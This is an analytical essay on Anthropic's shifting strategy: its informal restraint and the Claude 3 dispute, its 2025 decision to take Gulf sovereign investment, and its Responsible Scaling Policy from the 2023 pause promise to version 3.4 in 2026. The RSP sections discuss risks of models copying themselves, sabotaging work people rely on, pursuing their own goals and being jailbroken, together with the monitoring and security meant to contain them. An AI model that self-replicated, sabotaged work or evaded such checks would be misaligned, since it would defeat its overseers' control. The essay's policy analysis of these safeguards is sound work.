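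In August 2023, four months after the deck became public, Amodei gave the clearest public statement of Anthropic's change of course. He told Patel that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" of late 2022 and early 2023, the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but that once the ecosystem had changed, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". He said different circumstances called for different strategies.

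The stronger claims about a promise come from people's memories of private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022. As Gwern understood the policy, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones to the public, and would wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up.

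An Anthropic employee wrote in the LessWrong discussion that they remembered this differently. They said that when they were trying to understand the company's strategy before joining, they never got the impression that it would avoid advancing the state of the art. They remembered a vaguer strategy of thinking carefully about releases and improving capabilities for the sake of safety research.

These recollections carry some weight because Moskovitz and Gwern independently describe much the same policy, and the employee's comment in early 2023 fits it too. But they are still memories of conversations, and none of the three accounts includes a written commitment. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* seems about right in calling staying behind the frontier Anthropic's "vibe around 2022" and "not a hard public commitment".

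### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and said that Opus, the largest of its three versions, beat its peers on most common benchmarks. It also argued that working at the frontier was the best way to steer AI towards good outcomes for society. This looked like a broken promise to people who thought Anthropic had committed to staying behind.

It wasn't obvious that Opus had advanced the frontier. Understanding AI's *Claude 3* judged it a real rival to ChatGPT and reported that it scored 86.8% on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects, against 86.4% for OpenAI's model. But *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* points out that nearly all of Anthropic's GPT-4 figures were for the original March 2023 version. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, one version of which beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had results. Anthropic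 acknowledged in a footnote that others had reported higher scores for the newer model. One commenter tested models on 267 of the *New York Times*' Connections word puzzles. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3, and the best model from any other company 17.7.

The critic who quoted the deck thought Anthropic had misled people whether or not Opus beat its peers on benchmarks. If it didn't, the announcement was misleading, and if it did, Anthropic had misled those who believed it would hold back. The critic conceded that Anthropic had never publicly ruled out pushing the frontier, but objected that the company had let a false impression stand while benefiting from it, since engineers who worry about safety would rather work somewhere that isn't racing.

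Anthropic's defenders pointed to the RSP, which makes the company's pace depend on its safety measures and doesn't require it to stay behind anyone. The critic replied that the policy was equally consistent with staying behind, and that a reader who already believed the older promise had no reason to think the policy replaced it. Gwern said they should have read the policy more carefully and would probably stop sharing ideas with Anthropic for a while.

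Another commenter suggested that Anthropic did intend to stay at the frontier without pushing it much further until mid-2022, and that this changed in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps because of ChatGPT. This timeline fits the evidence best, because it agrees with what Amodei told Patel and explains why people who spoke to him in 2022 remember a restraint that the 2023 deck lacks. If it is right, Anthropic's fault was failing to tell people plainly that the strategy had changed. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* complains that the company still hadn't clarified the matter after Claude 3.

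This case counts against the idea that caution survives fundraising. Anthropic's informal restraint lasted until a competitor made it a disadvantage. Because the restraint was never written down, Anthropic could drop it without an announcement, and outsiders learned of the change by comparing a leaked investor document with what they remembered.

### Whether the two messages can be reconciled

Gwern saw no contradiction between the deck and the private assurances, because a company can have an uncatchable lead without selling its best model. If the market settled into two leaders, Anthropic and one other, a newcomer would have to spend perhaps $10 billion to build a competing model. The leaders could then cut their prices or release better models they had been holding back, and a newcomer who knew this would not try. Gwern compared this to Intel and AMD in computer chips. On this reading,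 Anthropic could stay level with OpenAI, or slightly behind it, and still be out of reach for a smaller company such as the French developer Mistral.

The critics answered that "anyone" would naturally include OpenAI, especially in a pitch for a billion dollars or more. They also doubted that investors would put that much into a company that had committed never to sell a clearly better product than its main competitor. Gwern replied that investors had accepted stranger terms, alluding to OpenAI's advice that they view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

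The wording supports Gwern a little more than the critics allowed. The sentence refers to "companies", in the plural, so "anyone" can reasonably mean anyone outside the leading group. But few investors reading the pitch would have pictured the company settling for second place, because the same fundraising effort aimed to take on OpenAI.

Some commenters defended the deck even if it exaggerated. One argued that start-ups routinely oversell themselves to investors, and that money that went to Anthropic might otherwise have gone to a company that cared less about safety. A critic replied that it goes well beyond ordinary overselling to tell investors you will soon be too far ahead to catch when you plan never to get meaningfully ahead. The critic also doubted that Anthropic's fundraising had made it any harder for OpenAI to raise money. The defender partly conceded this, but still thought it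 good if some of Google's and Meta's money and computing power went to Anthropic instead of their own projects.

Even in Gwern's version, caution is risky, though the danger is falling to third place rather than second. A lab that is securely one of two leaders can let its rival go first, because second place is comfortable, but coming third is a disaster. A company that isn't yet sure of its place among the leaders, as Anthropic wasn't in 2023, therefore has nearly as much reason to hurry as it would in a market with a single winner.

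### The forecast in late 2026

The 2025 and 2026 models are now out, and no company dominates the market. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). Anthropic has a larger lead in revenue, with $17 billion in the third quarter compared with about $10 billion for OpenAI (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). The true revenue gap is probably smaller, because Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full.

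Anthropic's rise shows how much ground a company that was behind in 2023 could still gain. Its annualised revenue reached only $100 million that year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, and OpenAI was much larger. This is a reason not to assume that the current leader will stay ahead, though it doesn't contradict the deck, which predicted that the leaders would become too hard to catch only later.

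Companies outside the leading group have kept up better than the deck suggested. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are some months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among open-weight models on an Artificial Analysis index. Customers with difficult work may pay a great deal to avoid the lag, but it is hard to call the closed models' lead impossible to close.

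Falling costs also help the followers. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a level of performance costs a little over a quarter as much after six months, so a leader has little time to charge high prices for it before cheaper alternatives arrive. But Epoch AI's example is the cost of running an existing model on test questions. Training the next frontier model is a separate expense, and Anthropic's spending commitments show how large it has become.

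Public rankings may also understate a lead. Fortune's *Anthropic raises $65 billion at record $965 billion valuation* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic was letting only selected users try a stronger model, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic said it wouldn't release the model widely until it had better safeguards against hackers. This resembles the reserve of unreleased models in Gwern's scenario. The funding round also shows that investors will pay a record price for a company that is holding back its best product, at least when they expect the delay to be short.

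The forecast of a single uncatchable winner has therefore been wrong so far. Gwern's weaker version, in which a few leaders stay ahead of everyone else, is still possible. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which were all serious competitors already in 2023.

### Failed or early, and the price of caution

Arguably, the deck was right about the mechanism but set the date too early. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that "the models help the models get better", and that eventually the models would do most of the work. In a 2026 interview with Patel, he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". A delay of that size would move the deck's window to 2027 or 2028.

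Self-improving AI, which is central to Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, seems to be getting closer. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so the exact figure deserves some doubt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports a similar rise, with its agents completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

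Both leading labs are speeding up, but that doesn't by itself put one further ahead. A rival six months behind on the same path stays six months behind, however fast they both progress. But each month of delay then creates a larger gap in capability. Suppose two labs are level and one pauses for three months. If capability doubles once a year, the other lab ends up about 1.2 times as capable. If AI researchers raise the pace to four doublings a year, it ends up twice as capable. Capability has no agreed unit, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

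If the forecast has failed, second place is worth a lot and caution costs fairly little. In the earlier worked example, a three-month delay costs $20 billion, and the threshold for waiting is a 2.2% risk of ruin. If the forecast is early, those figures move towards $90 billion and 16.4%. A lab that gives the two possibilities equal odds would put the cost at $55 billion and wait only if the risk exceeded about 7.6%. Even if the lab sees only a one-in-five chance that the forecast is early, the threshold is 4.1%, nearly double the 2.2% it would use if it dismissed the premise.

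A lab that believes the pitch was merely premature might do its slow safety work now, while it can still recover from a delay, or it might hurry to be ahead when the leaders do become too hard to catch. Investors who backed the lab because they expected it to win will prefer that it hurry.

The record better supports the first reading, since the date in the deck has arrived and several companies are still competing. The reading that the prediction was early deserves weight because AI research is visibly speeding up, but its predictions so far are also compatible with the first reading. It would become more convincing if the gap between the leaders and everyone else widened during 2027. If the decisive window instead moves later again, the company will have had a mistaken reason not to wait in every year since 2023.

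## The 2025 memo accepting investment from Gulf states

On 20 July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and conceded that this would "enrich dictators". Anthropic had refused money from Saudi Arabia a year earlier. By the time of the message, the period that the company's pitch deck had called decisive had already begun.

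### From a Saudi refusal to Gulf shareholders

CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds. Gulf investors could still buy into the company because the bankrupt exchange FTX owned a large block of Anthropic's shares, which its administrators were selling to repay creditors. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment, agreed to pay about $500 million. It is linked to Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. Hussain Sajwani, the chairman of the Dubai property developer DAMAC, bought another $50 million of FTX's shares with private money, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. Anthropic received nothing from these sales because the shares belonged to FTX.

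Anthropic took a bigger step about six weeks after the memo, when it accepted new money from a Gulf government. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, joined its Series F round in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) describes Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored. MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company, followed in February 2026.

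Anthropic's announcements confirm most of these investments. Anthropic listed QIA among the significant investors in Series F. In the next round, it listed QIA again and named MGX as one of five co-leaders (Anthropic, 2026). For Series H, it named MGX but not QIA. The business news site Zawya reports that QIA also took part in that round, which may well be right, because the announcements name only some of the investors. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) adds that MGX bought more shares in the November listing.

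| Date | Sale | QIA | MGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Series F, $13 billion | Named by Anthropic | Not named |
| February 2026 | Series G, $30 billion | Named by Anthropic | Named as co-leader |
| May 2026 | Series H, $65 billion | Reported by Zawya only | Named by Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Stock market listing | – | Reported by Varghese |

Most of the amounts invested are not public. bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) notes that nobody disclosed the size of QIA's first stake. None of Anthropic's three announcements gives a figure for either fund.

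MGX's spokesperson later said it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares at the closing price of $97.17 on the first day of trading. The gain excludes what MGX paid, so the stake was worth more than $20 billion, or roughly 1.1% to 1.5% of Anthropic at minimum, depending on whether unissued shares are counted. That makes MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding strategic partners and founders, according to the Chinese business news site Jiemian's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026).

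Abu Dhabi's total interest may be larger still. Sajwani's $50 million of FTX shares had grown sixtyfold, to about $3 billion. If ATIC paid a similar price and kept everything it bought, its $500 million would have become about $30 billion, more than MGX's entire gain. MGX therefore probably doesn't own all the shares ATIC bought, though it may own some. Varghese reports that Mubadala is one of MGX's founding partners and that MGX already held some Anthropic shares before Series G, but doesn't explain where those shares came from.

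### The argument of the memo

Wired obtained the memo, a Slack message, and published much of it the next day. Amodei first argues that the Middle East has "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that staying on the frontier is "substantially harder" without access to it, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

The pool of Gulf capital was enormous for Anthropic in mid-2025. The company's annualised revenue passed $5 billion that August, and its three funding rounds after the memo raised a total of $108 billion from all investors. But the size of the pool is a reason to take the money only if a company intends to spend on that scale. A lab content to study somewhat older models could have managed without Gulf money, as Anthropic had until then.

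"Substantially harder" is also a weaker claim than "impossible", and later events make it look less convincing. Anthropic still had most of its capital unspent in October 2026. Even if Gulf funds had supplied a quarter of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz counts, which is probably too high, the company would have had about $96 billion left without them. By the time of the listing, Bloomberg was reporting orders for close to seven times the shares on offer.

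Amodei could not have known this in July 2025. Annualised revenue rose from $5 billion to $47 billion in the nine months after August, and without that growth Anthropic would have spent its capital much faster. The cash also backs the company's spending commitments, which suppliers might not have signed with a poorer customer. The memo's forecast was therefore reasonable when he made it, but there is little sign that Gulf money kept Anthropic at the frontier.

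Amodei then proposed that Anthropic accept only financial stakes, with no say over the company and no promise to build anything in the region. This would enrich a government without giving it power over AI, but only if Anthropic could turn down an investor who asked for more. According to Wired, Amodei worried that the largest sums might be hard to raise without further concessions. He suggested finding out how much Anthropic could raise without them, which he expected to be many billions, and refusing any requests for more.

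The moral objection is that the investment makes dictators richer. Amodei called this "a real downside" and answered that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on. He is right, because a company that sells to the public can't stop bad people from using its products or buying its shares on an exchange. But few critics were asking for anything so broad. Anthropic could have had a rule against selling new shares to authoritarian governments, which is easy to apply because a company chooses its investors in a private round. It had already applied a version of that rule to Saudi Arabia and kept growing. The narrower rule is unworkable only if Anthropic needs those governments' money, so Amodei's answer depends on his argument about the frontier.

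Amodei expected accusations of hypocrisy and treated them as a communications problem. He argued that a company can, without contradicting itself, ask for a rule that binds everyone and, if it doesn't get one, reluctantly do what its competitors do. Anthropic had pushed for the US government to block large AI data centres in the Gulf. He wrote that after losing that argument, the company faced a race to the bottom in which rivals gained from ever closer ties to the region, and it had to make up some of the disadvantage in a less objectionable way.

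This argument is logically sound, since someone can vote for a higher tax without volunteering to pay it alone. In practice, it lets Anthropic justify following its competitors into almost anything, provided Anthropic has first lobbied against the practice and stops a little short of what they do. The argument also assumes that falling behind would be worse than joining in. The 2026 decision to drop the pause commitment rests on the same assumption.

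### Shares, data centres and who sets the terms

In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that democracies need to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world" so that authoritarian states can neither overpower them nor use AI to abuse their own people. Whether the memo contradicts the essay depends on what rights shares give their holders.

Amodei's distinction between investment and data centres has merit. A government with a frontier data centre on its territory physically controls the chips, and possibly the weights of any model stored there. It could seize them in a crisis or threaten to cut off the power. A shareholder doesn't control the chips or the weights, and Anthropic can keep its computers in the United States while a foreign fund owns 1% of the company. If setting the terms means controlling the technology, Anthropic could take Gulf money without giving up the principle.

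Anthropic appears to have kept to this distinction. When it announced Series H, it also described new agreements for computing capacity with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX, none of them Gulf companies. It did not say where all of that capacity would be located.

The distinction is weaker if power also comes from wealth. MGX's first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments from investors, so a $20 billion gain on one company is large even for MGX. MGX also builds the infrastructure Amodei was worried about. MGX and its partners own Aligned Data Centers and are investing another $5 billion to expand it. MGX also plans up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the AI developer Mistral and the public investment bank Bpifrance. Profits from Anthropic could pay for more of this. Still, Abu Dhabi was rich enough to build data centres before it owned any of Anthropic, and refusing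 its money would have slowed it only slightly.

The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) makes the critics' case in the most detail. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. The paper focused on China and criticised its government for using AI to censor speech and monitor dissidents. It did not mention that MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, owned part of Anthropic. MGX invested again later that month.

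The UAE bans political parties and has no free press, and Freedom House gives it 18 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security chief and also chairs G42, the AI company that helped found MGX. A researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab linked Tahnoun and G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government reportedly used for surveillance. The Intercept also quotes Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, who agrees with Anthropic about restricting chip exports to China but thinks the investment shows that its anti-authoritarian arguments are a cynical policy position.

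Tokson's inference goes further than the evidence. Anthropic can sincerely believe that authoritarian control of AI is dangerous and that a small shareholding doesn't amount to control. The policy paper's omission of the investment is harder to defend. A reader weighing a company's advice about authoritarian governments would want to know that one of them had invested in it, and one sentence would have been enough to disclose this. Anthropic declined to comment to The Intercept.

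### Influence without votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the founders' company holds 50.1% of general shareholder votes and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the board. No outside investor can win a vote against them, and a fund with 1% or 2% of the shares wouldn't come close anyway. MGX now has some votes because the shares sold in the listing were Class A, which carry one vote each. Anthropic has not said whether the funds' earlier shares are also Class A or the non-voting Class N, which is held mainly by strategic business partners.

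Investors can influence a company without voting, though, if the company wants something from them later. Amodei conceded in the memo that the implicit promise of money in future rounds could give Gulf investors "some soft power" and make their requests a bit harder to resist. Executives who hope to raise another few billion dollars may decide not to publish a critical report, even if no investor has threatened them.

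An investor's soft power depends on how hard it would be to replace, which creates a conflict in the memo. If Gulf money was hard to replace, Anthropic had a good reason to take it, but the funds had leverage over the company. If other investors would readily have supplied the same sum, the funds had no leverage, but Anthropic had little reason to accept their money. Amodei can avoid this dilemma only if the money was useful enough to justify the embarrassment but the company could still walk away. Anthropic was probably in that position by 2026. It is less clear whether it was in July 2025, since Amodei described the benefit as very large.

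Demand for Anthropic's shares since the memo has made it much easier for the company to walk away from Gulf money. MGX and QIA joined rounds alongside dozens of other investors, and a listed company can sell shares to anyone. Threatening to sell its stake would be a clumsy move for MGX, because a falling share price would also hurt MGX.

MGX has also invested in Anthropic's competitors. Varghese reports that it co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round and joined a $20 billion round at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. This weakens the idea that Gulf capital helps Anthropic catch up, because some of that capital also funds the labs Anthropic is trying to catch. If every lab takes the money, none gains much on the others, and Abu Dhabi owns part of each. Refusing alone would still put Anthropic at a disadvantage, which makes this another prisoner's dilemma.

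An investor with stakes in rival labs might put less pressure on a lab to hurry. Most of what a lab loses by waiting goes to its rival, as in the earlier worked example, so a fund with equal stakes in both would lose much less. MGX's stakes may be far from equal, and nothing suggests that it has asked any lab to slow down, but its financial interests still differ from those of an investor who has backed only one lab.

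No public evidence shows that a Gulf investor has changed any decision at Anthropic. Such evidence could include a Gulf data centre, a softer position on chip exports to the region, special access to models, or research withheld to avoid giving offense. The Intercept, which was looking for problems, reports none of these and says the UAE's influence is probably limited. It did find internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude. That points to an ordinary customer relationship, like those Anthropic has with companies all over the world.

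The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because self-censorship is hard to detect and outsiders don't know what the funds paid or whether they have side agreements. The May policy paper doesn't mention the UAE, but that can't settle the question. The company may have wanted to avoid upsetting an investor, or it may have left the UAE out because it was writing about China for an audience in Washington, where the UAE is a partner.

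Defenders can therefore say that the feared interference hasn't appeared, that Anthropic kept its data centres out of the deal as far as anyone can tell, and that Amodei was franker with his staff about the downsides than most chief executives would be. The critics have a stronger case about the principle. Anthropic turned down a Gulf government's money in 2024 for reasons of national security, then sought such money in 2025 because staying at the frontier had become more expensive and its rivals were already taking it, though neither Qatar nor the UAE had become more democratic. Amodei's remaining safeguard is a promise to refuse any further conditions. That promise will be hardest to keep if Anthropic's growth slows while its data centre bills continue, since few investors outside the Gulf can supply tens of billions of dollars at short notice.

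## The Responsible Scaling Policy, from a promise to pause in 2023 to a conditional one in 2026

Anthropic never made its refusal of Saudi money a written public rule, so Dario Amodei could change course on Gulf investors with a message to staff. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is harder to change because Anthropic published it in September 2023, cited it to governments, and needs its board's approval to revise it. Until February 2026, it included a promise to stop training stronger models whenever the company's safeguards fell behind. Anthropic then replaced that with a promise that depends on what its competitors do.

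### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) aimed the policy at catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. A chess program is ASL-1 and needs no precautions. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but added little real risk. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

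Each level has two kinds of safeguards. Containment measures mostly protect a model's weights from theft, and Anthropic promised to have them ready before training a model at that level. Deployment measures protect against misuse and had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. ASL-3 required security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the weights and would make theft expensive for a state. The model also had to withstand dozens of hours of attempts by leading experts to get seriously dangerous help from it.

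The pause came out of a fixed procedure:

1. Anthropic tests a model for the next level's dangerous capabilities each time its effective compute grows fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.
2. If a test gives a warning and the next level's containment measures are ready, Anthropic switches them on and continues training.
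3. If they aren't ready, it pauses training and checks whether the test was too sensitive. If so, it writes a better test, updates the policy and resumes.
4. If the model really is close to the next level, training stays paused until the measures are in place.
5. If the model has already passed the next level, Anthropic locks down the weights and considers deleting them.

The tests were meant to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided a warning at one check could therefore grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

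Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". Customers would keep their existing models during a pause. This was a serious promise for a company that depends on outside capital, because a pause it can't afford is unlikely to happen.

The 2023 policy rejected the argument that Anthropic later used to change it. In a footnote about avoiding a race to the bottom, Anthropic wrote that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's approach, described the policy as unilateral and called the pause commitment perhaps its most notable aspect.

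### The activation of ASL-3

Anthropic first loosened the policy in October 2024. In a review of the policy's first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin. It then doubled the testing interval to six months and replaced the margin with informal estimates. It also stopped treating early signs of self-replication as an automatic trigger for ASL-3. Relaxing a rule after missing it is a bad habit for a company that polices itself, even if a three-day delay hardly matters.

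Anthropic changed the policy in spring 2025, just before ASL-3 took effect. The 2023 version had required it to define ASL-4, and the tests for it, before training its first ASL-3 model. Anthropic dropped this requirement on 31 March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't emerge in distinct levels. By then it had described some of the more dangerous capabilities but had not worked out the ASL-4 safeguards.

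On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) no longer requires protection against "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under ASL-3.

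Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level comes from large numbers of amateurs using an unguarded model. It said this is more likely to result from a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable, but Holden Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some staff had believed that the company was aiming to stop such insiders, which he calls "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having". The old wording was ambiguous enough that Anthropic might have had to delay Opus 4 or find a temporary substitute, and the company resolved this by changing a footnote.

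The activation was a precaution. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a danger threshold if it couldn't show otherwise. Here the threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Besides the classifiers that block requests for such help, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy out a huge file of weights. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial.

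Anthropic's implementation of ASL-3 is the best evidence in the policy's favour, because the company spent money and annoyed some customers to guard against a danger it couldn't prove. But Anthropic also says it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost, so we can't tell from this whether it would have waited for safeguards it couldn't finish in time.

Version 2.2 of the policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that the judgment was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and two weeks later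 it removed the threshold.

### What version 3.0 put in place of the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
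| Helping expert teams make new types | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise governments on detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the models' behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that AI won't make a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating research, above all AI research | Ambitious security projects, records of all critical development work, alignment tests and reports with outside review | A strong argument covering the most capable states, AI with dangerous goals, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive |

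The main loss is in security. Version 2.2 would have required a model that dramatically sped up AI progress to have at least enough protection to stop states from stealing its weights. That level of protection, roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, now appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic has weakened its promise to build stronger protections, though Williams and Freund point out that it has not lowered any already in place.

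In exchange, Anthropic took on two publishing duties. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that the company grades itself on, such as building a method that outperforms the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, though it will try to avoid weakening one just because it can't reach it. By April it had completed two goals, launching its security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Launching the projects was much easier than making them work will be, and Anthropic has since set more detailed goals for them.

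Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms even if it adds little to the danger from competitors' models. Including internal models is an improvement, because a lab can do harm with a model it never releases.

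Anthropic must get outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see nearly everything and publish their opinion. But they review a written report, unlike embedded evaluators, who would have employee-like access to the company. Karnofsky says suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits that might review its reports.

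### When Anthropic would still delay, and who decides

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. Both involve a highly capable model, which the February text defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year.

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has such a model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
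- Competitors are safe. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards does not oblige it to delay.

This leaves out the most likely case, a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless or secretive, because one such competitor is enough to release Anthropic from both promises. In November 2026 OpenAI was close behind Anthropic in public rankings, and outside experts had given every leading lab a poor grade for its preparations against losing control of AI. On that evidence, neither promise would currently require a delay, however dangerous the next model was.

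The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report. The chief executive therefore decides on fundraising and, in ordinary cases, on delays that would make it harder.

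### The revisions up to July

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, clarified that the company could also pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover. The company said it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, but did not promise to. Version 3.2 gave the Trust a say over outside reviews. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses it if it can replace the scarce world-class specialists such a project would need, but the weapon only has to threaten harm comparable to COVID-19, whereas the February text required far greater harm.

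The most important revisions concern AI that automates AI research, because they determine which models count as highly capable and therefore when the promises to delay can apply. Under version 3.1, a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also cross if AI progress reached twice what could be expected without significant help from AI, as long as automation was a plausible cause and the trend could lead to further acceleration.

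Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, made the second test stricter. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. Suppose that the best historical rate multiplied effective compute by 9 each year, that progress without AI would since have slowed to a factor of 3, and that AI research tools have brought it back to 9. Two years at 3 would also give a factor of 9, so AI has doubled the speed of progress, and the threshold could have counted as crossed under version 3.1. Under version 3.4 the yearly factor would have to reach 81, which is two years of progress at the best historical rate.

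Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady rate of progress doesn't meet that definition. The definition is fair, but the company could build an extraordinarily powerful model, one that triples the pace of research as in this example (by a simple count of compute), without triggering either promise to delay.

Version 3.4 also changed who sees the unredacted Risk Reports. All staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to them, but now Anthropic must show them to at least 200 employees and give other cleared staff a version with minimal redactions. The company has grown a lot and has secrets to protect, but fewer people can now notice if a public report leaves out something important.

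### Anthropic's reasons, and whether they held in 2023

In version 3.0, Anthropic's main reason for making the pause conditional is that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds three difficulties it has met in practice. Its tests often can't show whether a model is dangerous, so its evidence for persuading others is weak. American politics has turned against regulation. And one company may be unable to build some of the safeguards for more powerful models. For instance, RAND says that nobody can currently achieve its highest security level and that doing so will probably take help from the national security community.

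The argument against pausing alone could just as well have been made in 2023. METR suggested that year that companies include an exception for that situation, and Anthropic chose a much narrower one. Anthropic also writes that it recognised from the start that a single company might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards, and that it hoped governments would be ready to help by then. It has since learned how slowly governments move and how little its tests prove. Those are good reasons to change a plan, but a reader of the 2023 policy would not have known that the pause depended on governments.

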